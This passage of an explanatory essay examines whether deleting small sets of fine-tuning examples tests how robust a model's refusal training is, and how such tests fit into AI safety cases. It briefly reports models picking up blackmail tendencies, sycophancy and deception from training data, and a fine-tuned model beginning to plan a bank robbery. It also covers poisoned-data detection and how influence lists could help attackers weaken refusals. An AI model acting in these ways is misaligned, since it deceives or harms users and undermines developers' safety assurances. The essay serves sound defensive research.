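Developers can use a deletion result to decide what to test next. If the 100 deleted examples all concern weapons, the model may have learned to refuse requests about fraud only by generalizing from weapons, so the developer should test those requests carefully. The evidence about how the model handles fraud would come from that test, not from the deletion result.

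The audit does count against the claim about the recipe, since a 1% change to the data produced models that miss the threshold. It also gives some evidence about causes. If refusal falls after the developer deletes 100 safety examples but not after deleting 100 random ones, the safety examples contributed to it, at least in combination with the rest of the data. But if refusal survives the deletion, the safety examples may still have taught it, because other examples may have taught the same thing.

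The causes of a behavior are harder to test in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own outputs. A developer can remove prompts or whole tasks, but there is no fixed set of example answers to delete. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This may be a better way to study causes in reinforcement learning than deleting data.

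### When the recipe matters

A fragile recipe matters in practice mostly because developers retrain models to fix mistakes or add new data, and reuse fine-tuning data for successors. A successor also usually starts from a different model. Influence rankings carry over only partly between models, so a deletion result for the old model is a reason to repeat the test on the new one, rather than a prediction of what the test will show.

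Other people may also follow a published recipe with less data. Tülu 3 has roughly 250 examples that correct a false premise about an invention, and a random 1% sample would contain two or three of them. A model trained on such a sample may lack some of the original model's narrow behaviors.

Developers sometimes have to remove fine-tuning data for reasons unrelated to the model's behavior. A person may ask for their conversations to be deleted, or a license may expire. A filter meant to remove duplicates or personal information may also remove examples that a behavior depends on. Developers may also need to remove data because of the model that produced it. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that it should be able to trace every downstream use of a misaligned model, so that it can remove the effects of the model's outputs if necessary, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a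 Chinese news report. If the misaligned model had written fine-tuning data, this could mean removing everything it wrote.

According to *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), engineers usually assure a system's safety from the start of development until they decommission it. They draw a boundary around the system that usually includes the parts the designer controls. A developer controls a model's fine-tuning data, so by this standard the data belongs inside the boundary, and changes to it need a safety argument.

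### Deletion tests in a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organized argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The argument divides a broad claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

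If a developer drops 3,000 examples and trains a replacement model, the best way to find out whether the replacement refuses harmful requests is to test it directly, so a deletion test wouldn't usually be the main evidence in a safety case. Deletion tests are more useful before the replacement exists. The developer can use them to assess whether a planned removal is risky and how much of the old safety evidence is likely to carry over. They are also useful to a developer that publishes a training recipe, because it won't get to test the models that other people train.

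If removing a small set of examples repeatedly lowers refusal below the threshold, that set is a counterexample to the claim about the recipe. Failing to find such a set is weaker evidence for the claim, because no useful certificate exists for a model of this size. A developer who finds a fragile set could mark its examples in the dataset and require new safety tests whenever someone proposes to remove them.

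Such evidence could be used under OpenAI's guidelines. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the guidelines call for automated and human review of training datasets. They also require a team member who didn't write the safety case to write a dissenting report on any weaknesses in it, and the training team has to respond. A fragile set would be worth including in that report. After a serious incident, the guidelines call for targeted ablation or resampling experiments to find the cause. Ablation means removing one component to see what changes, and that component could be part of the training data, although 卜 doesn't specify this.

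OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company manages a model from training to public release, using alignment training, sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring during research because it doesn't think alignment alone can prevent harm yet. Alignment matters more once employees can use the model outside the sandbox.

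Before allowing that, OpenAI runs two kinds of alignment test. One looks for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. The other replays records of work done with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to measure how the model tends to behave. Both test an already trained model, without retraining it on less of the data. This is reasonable for deciding whether to release a particular model, but it gives no direct evidence about the training recipe.

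The closest published work by a major developer is Google DeepMind's experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, in which dropping the relevant prompts barely changed the model's behavior. Google DeepMind presented the experiment as research, not as evidence for releasing a model. Developers may run deletion tests that they don't publish.

### A minimal report

Anyone who runs a deletion test should report enough detail for others to judge and repeat it. The table lists the necessary items, with example entries from a hypothetical audit that found no fragile set.

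| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Behavior | Refusal of 300 harmful prompts not used for scoring, labeled by two judges |
| Threshold, set in advance | At least 80% refused |
| Fraction removed | 100 of 10,000 examples (1%) |
| Selectors | Gradient similarity, a probe and a language model judge |
| Targeted runs | 4 screening runs per selector, then 12 new runs for the set with the largest drop |
| Random control | 12 runs, each without a different random 100 examples |
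| Full-data runs | 4 |
| Result | 88.1% after targeted removal and 89.4% after random removal, a drop of 1.3 points (95% interval: −1.2 to 3.8) |
| Side effects | Needless refusals and share of usable answers, before and after |

The interval assumes a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, estimated from the 24 targeted and random runs. It runs from a 3.8-point fall in refusal to a 1.2-point rise. The developer could then write: "Three selectors found no set of 100 examples whose removal took refusal below 80%, and removing the most damaging set they found probably lowered it by less than 4 points." Shortening this to "refusal is robust to losing 1% of the data" would be wrong, because a better selector might find a more damaging set.

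The last row helps the developer avoid mistaking a failed training run for a successful deletion, as Rosser and Lee nearly did. The developer should also keep a list of the deleted examples so that someone can later decide what to do about them.

### What to do with influential examples

A developer who has found influential examples can inspect or delete them, change their labels or answers, remove the source they came from, or add more examples that teach the desired behavior.

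| Option | Main cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Scoring the data, then reading | Can miss behavior that no single example shows |
| Delete | Scoring and retraining | Does little if similar examples remain |
| Relabel or rewrite | Deciding on the right answer | Can push the model too far the other way |
| Remove a source | Recording where each example came from | Also loses the source's good examples |
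| Add redundant examples | Collecting varied examples | Can cause needless refusals |

It makes sense to inspect the examples first, because the right remedy depends on whether they are mistakes. Goodfire ranked 378,000 preference pairs for $30 with a probe it had already built, and for $320 with gradients. Paying someone to read the results can cost much more. At a minute per example, reading 100 examples takes less than two hours, but reading the 30,000 pairs that Goodfire deleted would take 500 hours.

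Some signals are also hard to find by reading the documents, whatever the budget. In the November 2026 post *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda note that a language model judge can work well when the documents plainly show the behavior, but that its task is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. They cite experiments in which a student model trained on a teacher's responses picked up traits such as negative emotion and a tendency to blackmail. Traits could still pass to the student after researchers filtered out the documents that obviously displayed them. OLMo 3 similarly learned sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs.

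Deletion works best when there are few bad examples and the selector finds nearly all of them. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, using a method called DABUF. They mixed 97 unsafe answers from ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, into 41,573 ordinary ones. They also added 127 conversations in which the user's prompt could be unsafe but the answer was safe. A second dataset had 65 unsafe answers. The paper gives the unsafe share as below 0.025%, but these counts imply 0.23% and 0.16%.

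DABUF ranks training examples by how closely their gradients match those of a target set. Long harmful answers from the trained model make poor targets because they consist largely of ordinary words, which overwhelm the signal from the few unsafe ones. Pan and colleagues therefore used a safety classifier to pick out fewer than 200 suspicious training examples, checked them by hand, and used the confirmed ones as the target. For shorter outputs, such as those in their test of gender bias, they used the model's own answers.

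Measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, DABUF beat existing detectors by up to 7.5% at finding the unsafe conversations and by up to 44.1% at finding gender bias. Models retrained on the filtered data were also safer. This is good evidence that deleting a tiny share of the data can help when that share was planted to do harm. However, the safety tests for the two conversation datasets had only 30 and 20 prompts, so a single answer changes the attack success rate by 3 or 5 percentage points. Jiao and colleagues later found that the classifier WildGuard ranked unsafe examples much better than gradient methods when the data contained safe look-alikes, so it would be unwise to rely on DABUF alone.

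Changing labels or answers usually has more effect than deleting examples, but someone has to decide what the right answer is. That is easy for dangerous medical advice and much harder for a mocking poem about a politician.

A developer can remove a source without judging individual examples, and this can work even when none of them looks suspicious. When Goodfire did this with the OLMo 2 data, the math score didn't fall. Removing a source is only possible if the developer has recorded where each example came from. OpenAI's proposal to trace the uses of a misaligned model would require the same kind of record.

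The other four options mainly remove unwanted behavior. If a desired behavior depends on too few examples, the developer should add more. The results of Pham and colleagues give an idea of how many. With 250 safety examples among 20,000 ordinary ones, 14.4% of attacks on their model succeeded, and with 350, 10.5% did. A developer who could accept 14.4% but wanted to be able to lose 100 typical safety examples would therefore include 350. The extra examples need to come from several sources and use varied wording, because a single cleanup could remove all 350 if they were similar refusals from one source. The developer also needs to include harmless requests with helpful answers to limit needless refusals.

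Trying additional training can take little compute. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods and data to reduce ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Each attempt trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The best methods significantly reduced the problems, largely preserved general ability, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours, did worse. A developer whose model has a fragile behavior may therefore find it easier to reinforce the behavior than to protect every example it depends on.

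### Objections to deletion tests

Filters, expired licenses and deletion requests tend to remove related examples together. A filter based only on whether prompts are toxic could remove many of Pan and colleagues' 127 safe answers along with the 97 unsafe ones. This makes losing the worst-case subset quite realistic for refusals, which share an obvious feature, and less so for scattered examples with nothing in common. Critics of the econometric method argue that the worst-case subset may never go missing in practice. They are right if data disappears at random, and a developer who expects only random losses can test random removal alone. For other losses, it would also help to test realistic removals by retraining without each source in turn and without the examples each planned filter would remove.

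Cost is a serious objection for large models. The hypothetical audit in the table takes 40 training runs. If each run took half an hour, as in the experiments of Chen, Wen and Kirchner, the audit would take 20 GPU-hours and cost about $50 at Goodfire's assumed rate of $2.50 an hour. Forty full fine-tuning runs of a frontier model would cost vastly more, and few developers would pay for them. They could run the audit on a smaller model or with adapters, then repeat only the most damaging deletion at full scale. If the full-scale run is still too expensive, they should claim only that the small version of the recipe passed.

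Publishing the list of influential examples also creates a security risk. Someone trying to weaken a model's refusals could use it to decide which data to get taken down, or what kind of contradictory data to contribute. The developer doesn't need to publish the list, because the table above works without it. Outside experts could inspect the examples under an arrangement like the pilot described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026. In that pilot, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess OpenAI's models under protocols that include a secure on-site environment and rules for publication. Keeping the list secret would help much less with open datasets such as Tülu 3, since anyone with enough computing power can calculate the scores. An attacker who can fine-tune the model also has little use for the list, because adding a few harmful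 examples is easier.

The objection with the most evidence is that a behavior can survive the deletion of some training data and still disappear in later fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned finished chat models on harmless data, and in 84 of 138 cases harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. Among the runs they tracked step by step, those that ended with weaker refusal had already gained 9 of their eventual 22 points of harmful compliance after 25 updates, or 200 examples. Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank before it was trained on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, but afterward it gave an answer that began with planning the robbery.

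No deletion test would have predicted this, because the harm came from adding new data. The misalignment in Epifano's experiments likewise survived deletion but not further training. A developer who lets customers fine-tune a model therefore needs to fine-tune it on the kinds of data customers use and then measure refusal again.
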